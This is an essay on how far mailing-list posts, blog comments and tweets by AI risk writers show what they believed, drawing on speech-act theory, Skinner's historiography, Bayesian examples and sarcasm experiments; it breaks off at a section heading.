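# Reading informal online writing as evidence of what AI risk thinkers believed

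## The writing, its authors and what it means to call a text evidence of belief

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The debate about it has appeared in books and academic papers, but for much of its history it took place mainly online, in informal writing such as mailing list messages, blog posts, forum comments, chat logs and social media posts, which nobody edits or peer-reviews before they appear. Historians, journalists, critics and participants now use this writing to establish who believed what, and when. It is not obvious that the writing can show this, because a message can survive word for word for thirty years and still leave open whether its author meant it.

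### Why so much of the record is informal

The field grew up outside universities. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) describes an insular community with its own terminology and sources of knowledge. Silva and Oduro also used a language model to sort the papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research made up 0.5% of the papers in 2020 (about 35 papers) and 6.4% in 2025. The exact shares depend on how they defined safety, but it is clear enough that people had been arguing about dangerous AI on mailing lists for more than twenty years before the conferences accepted much research on it.

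Anyone who reads only the peer-reviewed work misses a good deal. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review limited to such work, notes that it excludes LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites it calls central platforms for discussion in certain communities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a sociological study, counts web forums among the core sites where the AI safety community sustains itself and produces knowledge. Histories of the field are also written informally, as in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, whose timeline of early ideas up to 1993 is a LessWrong post.

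Company publications are limited evidence of what staff believe. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, DeepMind and OpenAI began around 2022 to restrict what their staff could publish and post online, and a former OpenAI employee remembers an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal reviewers. An employee's offhand comment from 2010 may therefore be better evidence of what they think than a polished post from last year.

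### The venues and their habits

The Extropians mailing list of the 1990s belonged to the Extropy Institute and drew people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, many of whom called themselves libertarians. *A double feature on the Extropians*, which introduces two essays on the group, names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson among its prominent members. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who was posting there as a teenager, later became the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, wrote an introductory FAQ for the transhumanist movement (Bostrom 2003) and later the book *Superintelligence*. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University and a long-standing critic of Yudkowsky's forecasts. He invited Yudkowsky and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, to an online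 discussion of the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence makes the future very hard to predict (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

New subscribers received a set of rules, which the list's manager reposted in 1996 (McFadzean (1996), in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*). The list was for exchanging new information, "not as a forum for debating the basics". Anyone who argued for socialized medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect others to refute them and then ignore them. The archive must therefore understate disagreement about fundamentals, since people who disagreed had little reason to stay. Moderators otherwise rarely intervened. Russell (2001), in *List Rules Part 1*, defended this hands-off policy, which had lapsed only in extreme circumstances, as with the 1999 moratorium on arguing about guns.

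Yudkowsky had mixed feelings about the Extropians. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, which announced a new and more practical list, Yudkowsky (1999) described them at their height as extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but passed on complaints that they posted too much and did too little. His next project that mattered for AI risk was SL4, a mailing list that LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates to around 2001. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of his scale for how startling ideas about future technology are. *My recollection of how this all got started*, a participant's account, describes the big topic as whether artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities, would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called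 SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics. Its chat room was looser, and SL4's own page warned newcomers that the helpful stranger answering their questions might think the Singularity was a kind of fish.

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and Hanson became the main contributors to Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human rationality. They now wrote signed essays for any passing reader, with comments underneath, rather than messages to subscribers. They also argued there about whether an AI could improve itself explosively fast. Yudkowsky's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the exchange in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The book format made the blog posts look more like considered scholarship than they were.

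LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias posts in February 2009. According to an early description in *everything-list and the Singularity*, Bostrom's institute at Oxford sponsored the site, with Yudkowsky effectively "owning" it. It attracted people who wanted to reason better and who liked long arguments, explicit probabilities and strange hypotheticals. Readers vote on posts and comments, so a high score is evidence of what readers liked and only indirectly of what the writer believed. More technical work moved to the AI Alignment Forum. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, it opened under that name in October 2018 so that established researchers could discuss new ideas and newcomers could join them. Paul Christiano has written at length on both sites. He is also the lead author of a 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences, which *Toward a Theory of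 Value in AI Alignment* (2026) treats as canonical.

The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The forum's writers include researchers, charity staff and donors. Its guidelines encourage people to post imperfect ideas rather than none, and suggest opening a post with an "epistemic status", a note on how certain or serious the author is. This note makes a post better evidence of belief, but posts without one are worse evidence because the forum welcomes half-formed ideas.

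Around 2013, several prominent writers left LessWrong for personal blogs where, according to LessWrong's history, they could develop their own voice without worrying about the bounds of the site. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex in February 2013. Bloggers write for regular readers who know the running jokes, but search engines and links also bring in people who don't.

On X, formerly Twitter, the writers also include heads of companies and famous scientists, such as Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Posts are mostly short, and strangers see them. Anyone can share a post, with their own comment, to followers who never saw what it was replying to.

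### Credence, assertion and endorsement

A person's credence in a claim is how strongly they believe it, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not tomorrow has a credence of perhaps 0.6 that it will rain.

To assert something is to present it as true, so that others can hold the speaker to believing it. If a speaker tells a neighbour "It will rain tomorrow, so don't hang out the washing", and then admits to having had no view on the weather, the neighbour can fairly complain.

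An author endorses a claim when they put it forward as true, rather than mentioning, exploring, supposing or joking about it. A history teacher who writes "The king answers only to God" on the board to explain a seventeenth-century doctrine does not endorse that claim.

Someone could sincerely say "It will rain tomorrow" with a credence of 0.7 or 0.99, so even a sincere assertion shows only roughly what the writer's credence is. If the writer has not endorsed the sentence, it shows almost nothing about their credence.

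When is a text evidence that its author held a view? In probability theory the answer is short: when the author was likelier to write it holding the view than not holding it. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of those two probabilities, and a reader should multiply the prior odds by it:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text, if the author holds the view) ÷ P(text, if the author does not)

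How strongly a message suggests that its author held a view depends partly on how often people in that venue write such things without meaning them, which the message alone doesn't reveal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one poster in ten on a mailing list holds some alarming view, so the odds are 1 to 9. A poster who holds it has a 30% chance of writing a certain message, and one who doesn't has a 10% chance, because people on this list joke and argue for positions they reject. The message is three times as likely to come from a poster who holds the view, so the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the same message appeared in a venue where only 1% of those who reject the view would write it, and the other numbers stayed the same, the ratio would be 30 and the probability about 77%.

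### From a belief to a quotation

A belief becomes a quotation in several steps. An author holds a view, decides to write and chooses words. A reader interprets those words, and later somebody quotes them. The intended meaning is what the author meant, and the perceived meaning is what a given reader takes the text to mean. Six problems can make these meanings differ from each other, or make both differ from what the author believed.

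**Unendorsed thought experiments** may not express any view the author held. The author supposes that a premise is true and works out what would follow, perhaps to show that the premise is absurd. A reader who misses the word "suppose" may take the consequences as confident claims.

An author engaged in **provocation** picks a claim for its effect, to wake people up or to see who can refute it, and may believe a milder version. Authors also choose to leave a great deal out of the record. Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list treated every post as semi-confidential unless its author marked it public, and the signature on his announcement read, "Unless otherwise specified, I'm not telling you everything I think I know." Archives are incomplete too. A commenter on *An interactive version of the Extropians mailing list* points out that one archive of the Extropians list stops about a year and a half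 before the next begins. Failing to find a statement of a view is therefore weak evidence that a writer never held it.

Word choice creates three problems. **Irony** is saying one thing and meaning another, often the opposite, and readers can miss it. Nobody will cite the SL4 fish as evidence of what the list's members thought the Singularity was, but most jokes are less obvious. **In-group terms** look like ordinary English but have special meanings. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for AI whose goals would make it safe and beneficial for humanity, and an outsider could easily think it meant polite AI. **Casual probabilities** are numbers that writers give for how likely they think something is, without explaining how they got them. The common example is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Speakers often leave out which catastrophe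 they mean and by when, so two people who both say 10% may have very different views.

Even a well-informed reader can be unsure what a writer believes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* wrote that "sometimes I find it hard to understand what your position actually is", and then offered a numbered reconstruction of it. The reply addresses Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. If Legg wrote the comment, then a specialist who knew the vocabulary and could ask Yudkowsky directly was still unsure of his position.

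**Context collapse**, in which a text written for one audience reaches others who lack its background, causes problems at the last two steps. The Extropians anticipated this. In the list's welcome message, McFadzean told subscribers to expect that others might forward their posts and that a public archive would keep them. He also quoted the list member Hal Finney, who warned that ideas commonplace on the list, such as immortality or a world without governments, "might seem absurd" to people who hadn't read the recommended books. Quotation can also remove qualifiers. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel "currently seems to be thinking" of an AI that grows in intelligence slowly. Without "currently seems", Yudkowsky's passing impression reads as Goertzel's settled doctrine. Authors do sometimes notice a quotation they dislike. When Bill Hibbard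 objected in 2006 to the treatment of his 2001 ideas in a draft chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) answered him in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message sent to four mailing lists.

It can still be reasonable to take informal writing at face value. Many of these authors valued candour and, over years of writing, returned to the same claims in front of people who would challenge them. People rarely keep up a joke that way, and a view that someone defends at length against objections is much more likely to be sincere. But people tend to quote single striking sentences, which jokers and provocateurs also try to write.

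Different kinds of evidence help with different steps. Philosophers of language and historians have theories of how to infer what a speaker meant from their words. To study irony and lost context, experimenters can show people messages whose intended meaning is known and count how often they recover it. For casual probabilities, surveys vary the elicitation (the wording of the question, the answer scale and any examples) to see how far the numbers move. Collections of old predictions show how much judgement goes into coding, which means turning free text into standard data by fixed rules. Documented disputes, in which an author has answered a reader's interpretation, help with provocation, thought experiments and in-group terms. Bets, conduct, private letters and later testimony come from outside the text and are the best check on whether the author held the view.

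## What theories of meaning and history say about inferring belief from text

When a neighbour says that the shops are shut, the listener concludes that the neighbour believes it. People routinely make this inference without noticing. It works because speakers and listeners share expectations about what remarks are for, and philosophers of language have tried to make those expectations explicit since the 1950s. They mostly had conversation in mind, where people can see each other and ask questions. A reader of a mailing list archive can do neither, so the theories are useful partly because they help identify what that reader lacks.

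### Assertion and sincerity

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin began with sentences that look like statements but perform actions. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet, and it would be odd to ask whether the sentence is true. Austin came to think that stating a fact is an act of the same general kind. He distinguished uttering words with a certain meaning from the illocutionary act, which is what a speaker does in uttering them, such as warning, guessing or conceding. He separated both from the effects of the words, such as alarming somebody. A hearer can understand every word of his example "It is going to charge" and still not know whether it is a warning. Similarly, "A machine will outthink us by 2010" could be a forecast on one mailing list and a dare on another.

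Some acts require the speaker to have a certain thought or intention. A man who says "I promise" without intending to keep his word has still promised, but insincerely. Austin found that statements can be insincere in the same way. "The cat is on the mat, but I do not believe it is" sounds outrageous, although both halves could be true together. A statement therefore doesn't logically entail that the speaker believes it. The rule is that speakers should believe what they state, and they can break it.

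The American philosopher John Searle, who developed Austin's work, argues in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* that anyone who states something expresses the belief that it is so, even when lying. Belief is the sincerity condition of assertion, meaning that a speaker must hold the belief to assert it sincerely. A reader can get the expressed belief directly from an assertion, but needs a further inference to conclude that the author held it.

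People can express a belief more or less strongly. Searle contrasts "I solemnly swear that Bill stole the money" with "I guess Bill stole the money", and notes that when someone puts forward a hypothesis, the degree of belief and commitment "may approach or even reach zero". Informal writing is full of phrases like "my guess is" and "one possibility is that". Omitting them from a quotation changes the speech act it reports, for example by presenting a guess as an assertion.

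Searle also borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective wrote "bacon" and the man bought pork chops, the detective can correct his list, but the shopper can't fix his mistake by changing the word on his. Forecasts are like the detective's list and promises are like the shopper's. A founder who writes "We will have safe AI by 2015" could be making a forecast or a promise. A forecast expresses the belief that it will happen, whereas a promise requires only that the founder intends it and, as Austin notes, thinks it feasible.

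All this applies to serious speech. Austin set aside jokes, poems and lines spoken on a stage, which he called "parasitic" on normal use. That was reasonable for his purposes, but a reader of informal writing also needs to know whether a post was serious. The sincerity condition offers no test for this, because it only covers what follows if the post was serious.

Austin also criticized people who use their private thoughts to excuse themselves from what they said. In Euripides' play, Hippolytus says that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not, and Austin replies that "our word is our bond". Whether an author is answerable for a claim is a separate question from whether the author believed it. If a writer posts a reckless claim with no sign of joking, readers can fairly hold the writer to it, even if a private letter later proves that the writer never believed it.

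### Using a sentence and mentioning it

A writer can mention a sentence, meaning say something about it, without using it to say something. "Machines will never think" could be a writer's own claim, but a writer who says "'Machines will never think' was a tired line by 1960" only mentions it. Austin drew a related distinction between quoting a person's words, which a good mimic can do without understanding them, and reporting what the person said.

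On a mailing list, this distinction can depend on one character. Email programs conventionally put an angle bracket in front of quoted lines. If a copy loses the bracket, a claim that the writer was about to rebut looks like the writer's own.

A writer can also use a sentence without endorsing it. Someone who writes "If machines can improve themselves, humans will lose control" uses two shorter sentences but asserts neither. The writer is committed only to the connection between them, and may think machines will never improve themselves.

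### What people mean beyond what they say

People communicate much that they do not state. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagines a teacher writing a reference for a candidate for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the candidate's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Readers will conclude that the candidate is bad at philosophy, though the teacher never says so. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

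He explains this by arguing that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate. They expect speakers to give enough information, to avoid saying what they believe is false or lack evidence for, and to be relevant and clear. When a speaker openly breaks one of these maxims, the hearer looks for a meaning that would make the remark cooperative. The teacher obviously knows more about the candidate and knows that the reader wants that information, so he must be holding back something he would rather not write down.

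Irony also depends on shared knowledge. A man whose friend has just betrayed him says "X is a fine friend". His audience know about the betrayal and know that he is aware of this, so they take him to mean the opposite. Grice lists what a hearer needs to work out an implicature: the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, other background knowledge, and the fact that both sides have all this and know or assume that they do. A stranger who finds the sentence in an archive has the words and perhaps some of the rest.

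Grice's account also explains some habits of informal writers. Yudkowsky warned in his signature line that he wasn't telling readers everything he thought he knew. This is what Grice calls opting out, as when someone says "my lips are sealed", and it means readers can't infer much from what Yudkowsky leaves unsaid. Similarly, a writer who says "We're probably doomed" may not be reporting a probability. Grice gives the example of someone who says of a man's wife, "She is probably deceiving him this evening", with no evidence about this evening. Grice thinks the speaker is really commenting on her character.

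Grice's theory of implicature has limits. He doubted that one natural basis for cooperation, a tacit quasi-contract between the parties, fits quarrels or letter writing, both of which are common on mailing lists. He also thought that many remarks have an open list of possible implicatures, so there may be no single right answer when a critic claims to know what an author was "really saying". An author can cancel an implicature by adding a clause such as "but I don't mean that he's dishonest". A clause added ten years later is better treated as testimony, since the author now has reasons to remember the remark kindly.

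### Defoe in the pillory

*The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, an anonymous pamphlet, went on sale in London in December 1702. It was written in the voice of an angry High Church Tory and proposed to rid the nation of Dissenters, Protestants who worshipped outside the Church of England, by banishing anyone found at their meetings and hanging the preachers. Parliament was then debating a bill to close a loophole that let Dissenters hold public office, and real clergymen were preaching in nearly the same tone. Some High Churchmen reportedly admired the pamphlet, and many Dissenters were terrified.

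Daniel Defoe, the author, was himself a Dissenter. He had meant to make the High Church party look monstrous by stating its position without the usual decorum. When his name came out, both sides were furious. The House of Commons had the hangman burn the pamphlet. Defoe pleaded guilty to seditious libel in July 1703, stood in the pillory on three days, and stayed in Newgate prison until November. In a *Brief Explanation* he protested that nobody who paid attention to the pamphlet's content and style could have missed the irony.

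Defoe's protest isn't convincing. His readers in 1702 shared his language, city and politics, and they paid close attention, but they didn't know he had written the pamphlet, and knowing that would have settled the matter. Someone who says "a fine friend" to people who know about the betrayal can expect them to catch the irony, but Defoe withheld his name and imitated his targets too well. His case shows that readers can miss irony even when they are attentive and share the writer's background, and psychologists have since tested how often readers miss it.

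### Skinner on what an author was doing

Quentin Skinner, a Cambridge historian of political thought, used Defoe's pamphlet as an example. A historian of religious toleration who took it literally would get Defoe's position exactly backwards. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), Skinner rejected two orthodox ways of understanding a work, studying the text by itself, over and over, and explaining it by the social conditions that produced it. He argued that neither reveals how the author meant what was said. Close reading will never uncover what he called oblique strategies, such as irony, and neither will knowing the author's class and income. The historian has to find out what the author was doing in writing the text, such as attacking an opponent, defending a friend or mocking a fashion. In a later chapter, *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts*,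 Skinner traces this idea to Wittgenstein and Austin.

Skinner spends much of the 1969 article listing mistakes that he calls mythologies, because historians who make them end up telling legends about the writers they study. In the mythology of doctrines, a historian assembles scattered or incidental remarks into a theory that the writer never held. Skinner's example is the fourteenth-century writer Marsilius of Padua. From a few phrases, scholars "discovered" his views on the separation of powers, a subject he could not have meant to contribute to. Someone who searches twenty years of a living person's forum comments for every use of "control" can make the same mistake.

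The mythology of coherence is the assumption that an author must have had one consistent system, and that historians should explain away the contradictions. But people think inconsistently and change their minds. Yudkowsky posted to the Extropians as a teenager and was still writing about AI in middle age, so nobody should expect everything he wrote to fit together.

Historians fall into the mythology of prolepsis when they describe an early text by what it later led to. Members of SL4 who argued in 2001 about whether general AI would be safe by default were not taking sides on the regulation of chatbots, even if people now use their arguments for that purpose. Historians fall into the related mythology of parochialism when they read a familiar idea into unfamiliar words. The remedy for both is the article's rule that nobody can describe an author as doing something the author could not have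 recognized as a description of what he was doing.

Skinner adds that such interpretations may portray an author in a way the author would reject. We can only imagine how Marsilius would have responded, but most writers on AI risk are alive, and some of them reply. Their replies deserve weight but aren't conclusive, since authors also make their past views sound neater than they were.

Skinner argues that readers can recover the intentions he cares about, because anyone who knows the conventions of a debate can recognise a move in it, much as a chess player can recognise a threat. This is his reply to the objection that nobody can recover an intention. In 1946 the literary theorists W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley had argued that an author's intention was neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a poem.

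That reply works for ordinary cases but fails for Defoe, whose readers knew the conventions perfectly and still misread what he was doing. They learned of their mistake from information about the author. So the objection is correct that a text and its conventions can't make an intention certain, but historians needn't give up. Wimsatt and Beardsley were concerned with how to judge poems, which a critic can perhaps do without asking about the poet. A historian who asks what Bostrom believed in 1998 is asking about his mind, and has to settle for a probable answer.

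Skinner's method also doesn't by itself establish what an author believed. A historian who knows that Defoe was mocking a proposal can fairly safely conclude that he rejected it. But when an author was seriously arguing for a claim, the historian still has to ask whether the author believed it.

### Defending a claim without believing it

Several philosophers think that serious, honest people often argue for things they don't believe. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, and acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise when deciding what to do or think. People can choose what they accept but not what they believe, as when a defence lawyer accepts a client's innocence for the length of a trial. Bas van Fraassen had made a similar distinction for science in *The Scientific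 Image* (1980). In his view, a physicist who accepts a theory of electrons need only believe that it is right about what people can observe. The physicist can work with the theory and use its terms while staying agnostic about electrons.

AI forecasting gives people good reasons to accept what they don't believe. A researcher might think that human-level AI is probably thirty years off but plan for ten, because the research would matter most in that case. The researcher's posts will then contain serious, unqualified statements about what happens in ten years, and a reader who collects them will get the researcher's forecast wrong.

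Alexandra Plakias goes further in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust* (2022) and argues that no norm requires authors to believe what they publish. She restricts the claim to philosophy and defends it with the case of Rayna, a conscientious but insecure graduate who publishes a chapter because her adviser suggests it. When critics reply, Rayna becomes less confident but keeps defending the argument because her job depends on it. The argument is correct, but a rule that authors must believe their papers would have kept it out of print. Such a rule would also favour arrogant authors over humble ones.

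Plakias's critics think readers lose something when philosophers publish claims they don't believe. Sarihan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, asks whether a reader who learns that an author disbelieves a claim should find out why before judging it. If the reason bears on the claim, an author who keeps quiet is withholding evidence. Plakias answers that an author's belief is at most a stand-in for evidence, and that papers have to present the evidence itself, which is why journals can review them without knowing who wrote them. This seems right for judging an argument, but it doesn't help a historian who wants to know what the author believed, including any doubts the author concealed.

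Will Fleisher's objection, which Plakias also discusses, is more useful for reading forums. He would let authors disbelieve claims they put forward to stimulate debate, but not claims that readers will take on trust, such as a summary of what others have written. By that standard, a forum poster's report of what happened at a workshop is better evidence of belief than the same poster's grand thesis about the future. Plakias replies that one claim can play both roles, since an expert will argue with a sentence that a novice believes. The criticism is fair, and it also fits what happens when an insider's provocation reaches the public.

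Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, extend the argument to science. Philosophers have proposed rules for assertion, such as that people should assert only what they believe or can justify. Dang and Bright apply these rules to the main results of scientific papers and find that successful science has broken them. Their example is the physicist William H. Bragg, who championed a particle theory of X-rays in the early twentieth century. They also argue that, in the long run, science depends on not holding its conclusions to such rules. Basu (2024), in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, is more critical of publishing without belief. Academics, like journalists, work under pressure to publish, and Basu connects the practice to the incentives behind fake news.

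The dispute is mostly about what authors ought to do, but what they actually do matters more for reading old texts. Plakias concedes that the answer is "probably yes" when asked whether philosophers believe the views they defend in print. A reader who assumes that an author believes what they wrote will therefore usually be right, though some authors don't. She also mentions advocacy bias, the tendency to become convinced of a position by defending it. An author who posted an idea in March to provoke an argument may believe it by December, so their later sincerity is poor evidence of what they thought when they first posted.

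### How much credence does sincere advocacy imply?

In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Zach Barnett asks how philosophers can be sincere about views that so many of their equals reject. Barnett starts from conciliationism, the position that disagreement with people as capable as oneself should often make one withhold belief. If that is right, philosophers are irrational if they believe their controversial views, and seem insincere if they defend them without believing them. Barnett proposes that a philosopher's view should be whatever seems right to them when they set aside other people's opinions.

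He supports this with a puzzle about a team of five who must choose between two answers to a logic problem. Each player works alone, then they vote in turn and submit the majority answer. Vi is right 90% of the time and the other four are each independently right 75% of the time. Vi votes first, against the second player's answer. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, the second player should now give their own answer a probability of only 25%, because the chance that they are right and Vi is wrong (0.75 × 0.10) is a third of the chance that Vi is right and they are wrong (0.25 × 0.90). But they should still vote for their own answer, because a team whose members all do so is right about 93% of the time, while a team that copies Vi is right 90% of the time.

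A person can have two credences about the same claim. An independent impression comes from their own reasoning before they adjust for what others think, while an all-things-considered view also gives weight to others' views. A forum post may express either. A logic team combines its members' impressions in a final vote, but a forum has no such vote, so a reader who takes every post as a final judgement can easily think the writers are surer than they are.

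Philosophers disagree about how low someone's credence in a view can be while they sincerely hold it. Barnett discusses Sanford Goldberg's proposal that people who hold a philosophical view "speculate" that it is true, meaning that their credence is above 0.5 but they admit the evidence doesn't warrant belief. Barnett points out that a moral philosopher might give one theory 0.4 and its two rivals 0.3 each, and it would be natural to call them a supporter of the first theory. In that case, the supporter only has to think the theory more likely than each rival. The logic team example doesn't meet even that condition, since the second player votes for the less likely answer. Barnett's argument is the stronger one, and it follows that sincere advocacy by itself sets no firm lower limit on all-things-considered credence.

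In *Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher lists further attitudes that philosophers have offered as substitutes for belief, including hypothesizing. Most forum writers have never heard of these distinctions. They can still have the attitudes, but they are less likely to say which one a post expresses.

### Is unguarded writing more candid?

There is a good case that informal writing is better evidence than published papers. Journals reward strong claims, and people need publications to get jobs. Plakias doubts that carefully hedged papers get as much attention as bolder ones. Companies and campaigners choose public statements for their strategic effect. Someone replying to a stranger's comment has less to gain from misrepresenting their view, and can add "60% confident" without a referee objecting. Grice offers a simpler reason, that telling the truth is much easier than inventing lies.

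This argument gives good reason to doubt that writers were deliberately deceiving readers, but little reason to rule out other differences between what they wrote and what they believed. A writer without an editor is freer to confess an unpopular opinion, but also freer to joke, exaggerate, or briefly try on an idea. Forums also create their own incentives, because readers vote on posts and striking ones spread.

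If informal writing is candid, an author's silence about a view is some evidence that they didn't hold it, just as mentioning it is evidence that they did. Suppose someone who held the view would have a 60% chance of mentioning it on a mailing list over several years, and someone who didn't would have a 10% chance of writing something similar. Finding nothing in a complete archive should then lower our credence that the author held the view from 0.30 to about 0.16.

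Even a completely candid post may not settle what its writer believed, because that depends on what belief is. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes people who sincerely endorse a claim while their decisions and spontaneous reactions point the other way. One of them, Juliet, professes that all races are equally intelligent but is implicitly racist. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* describes one account on which sincere endorsement on reflection is enough, or nearly enough, for belief. On that account, candid posts would be excellent evidence. But someone might sincerely post that the world will end in ten years and still pay into a pension every month. If belief also includes how a person lives, their posts alone cannot settle whether they believe it.

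### Putting numbers on a text

A reader can combine all this using Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds that a writer held a view by the strength of the evidence. The theories help mainly with estimating the chance that someone who didn't hold the view would write the text anyway. That person might be joking, mentioning the view without asserting it, supposing it, provoking, or arguing from a premise they accept without believing, and the estimate should cover all of these possibilities together.

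Take an invented case with a prior of 0.30, in which a holder of the view has a 0.20 chance of writing the text and a non-holder a 0.05 chance. The probability that the author held the view is then

(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.060 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 0.63

Now suppose the text comes from a venue that rewards drama, so that a non-holder has a 0.15 chance of writing it. The sum becomes

0.060 ÷ (0.060 + 0.105) ≈ 0.36

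The words are the same in both cases. In the first they double the reader's credence, and in the second they barely move it.

A venue that encourages drama weakens the evidence only if it raises the chance of writing the text proportionally more for people who don't hold the view than for those who do. If it also tripled the chance for holders, from 0.20 to 0.60, the probability that the writer holds the view would return to 0.63. A perfect parody is the extreme case. Defoe wrote almost exactly what a real High Church zealot would have written, so readers could learn almost nothing from the text about whether he was sincere and had to rely on their prior. For an anonymous Tory pamphlet in 1702, that prior strongly favored the wrong conclusion, that the author was sincere.

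Different priors also explain some persistent disagreements. A friend of the author who starts with a prior of 0.10 will end at about 0.31 if the sentence appeared in the sober venue and 0.13 if it appeared in the dramatic one. The friend and the critic can read the same sentence with equal care, agree about how people on that list write, and still end up on opposite sides of 50%.

More texts give stronger evidence if they are independent. Two sober messages of the first kind would raise the credence from 0.30 to about 0.87, whereas five of the dramatic kind would raise it only slightly more than one sober message would. A running joke that an author repeats five times counts as closer to one message than to five.

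How a reader found the text matters just as much. Suppose people who hold an alarming view express it in 4% of their posts, and people who don't hold it write something that looks the same in 1% of theirs. If a reader opens one of a writer's posts at random and finds the view there, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 and the credence again rises from 0.30 to 0.63. If a critic instead searches a hundred of the writer's posts for an alarming sentence, and the posts are independent, the chance of finding at least one is about 98% if the writer holds the view and about 63% if not. Finding one therefore raises the credence only to 0.40. Anyone who quotes an old post as evidence of belief should say how many others they read to find it, and how many of those were evidence against the belief.

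## Experiments on whether readers can tell irony and recover lost context

Experiments can measure how often people misread ordinary messages, which we can't learn from Defoe's readers misjudging one famous pamphlet. Psychologists ask a writer to be sarcastic or serious, give the message to a reader and count how often the reader gets it right. Computer scientists have asked people on social media which of their own old posts they meant sarcastically, and then shown those posts to strangers. Both kinds of study give rough values for the probabilities used in Bayes' rule.

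### Sarcasm by e-mail

*Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005) describes five of the best-known experiments. In the first, twelve students wrote e-mails on a set of topics, trying to convey a particular tone. They expected readers to identify the tone correctly for 97% of the topics, but readers did so for 84%.

In the second experiment, 29 pairs of students sent each other sarcastic and serious statements, either by voice or by e-mail. Listeners judged nearly three quarters of the statements correctly, while e-mail readers did no better than chance (50%). Senders who typed were about as confident as those who spoke.

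The two tasks were different, which makes the fall from 84% to chance less alarming than it looks. Students who write their own messages can choose words that give the tone away, such as praise too extravagant for anyone to mean. In the second experiment, the researchers supplied statements that made sense either way, so often only the sender's voice could convey the tone. The e-mail result therefore shows what happens when the words contain almost no clue. The 84% is probably closer to what writers achieve when they are trying to be understood, though it comes from only twelve people. A whole forum post resembles the first task because its author chose the words, but a single sentence taken from it can resemble the second.

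Kruger reports in *E-mail Etiquette*, a short summary of the research, that misunderstandings were common even when the sender and recipient knew each other.

Kruger and his co-authors used the last two experiments to look for the cause of the overconfidence. They suspected egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view. A writer who means a line sarcastically hears it in a sarcastic voice, while the reader gets only the words. In one experiment, senders became less overconfident when they first had to say their messages aloud in the wrong tone. In the other, some senders watched a video of the jokes before e-mailing them. These senders had higher expectations of how funny the recipients would find the jokes than the other senders did, although the recipients had only the text.

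This matters when an author protests, years later, that anyone could see a post was a joke. The author may be honestly reporting how it sounded to them. Their account is some evidence of what they intended, but poor evidence that their readers were careless.

There seems to be no well-known direct replication of these experiments. The closest later work, *Overconfidence at the Keyboard* (Riordan and Trichtinger, 2016), reports three experiments on emotion in e-mails. In one, participants wrote an e-mail to convey a particular emotion and sent it to both friends and strangers, who rated it for eight basic emotions. Writers expected their friends to understand them better than strangers would, but the friends were no more accurate. Readers were also confident, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Riordan's summary was that readers can tell that a writer is angry but not how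 angry. If the same holds for worry about AI, a reader could recognise that a poster was worried and still badly misjudge how likely the poster thought a catastrophe was.

The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*, which summarises research on sarcasm in messages, describes two further studies. In one, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 42 students to imagine having a bad meal at a restaurant someone had recommended, then e-mailing that person that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". Students who had just written about a time when they had power over others were more likely to assume that the recipient would see the sarcasm. Well-known bloggers might make the same mistake with their followers, but one experiment with 42 students can't establish that.

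In the other study, Dominic Thompson and Ruth Filik asked people to reword text messages to make clear whether they were sarcastic or literal. The participants used the winking face and the face with its tongue out almost only to mark sarcasm. A wink in an old message is therefore good evidence that its author was joking. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that the author was serious, because the participants were following instructions to make themselves clear and most posters aren't.

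### Authors who labelled their own tweets

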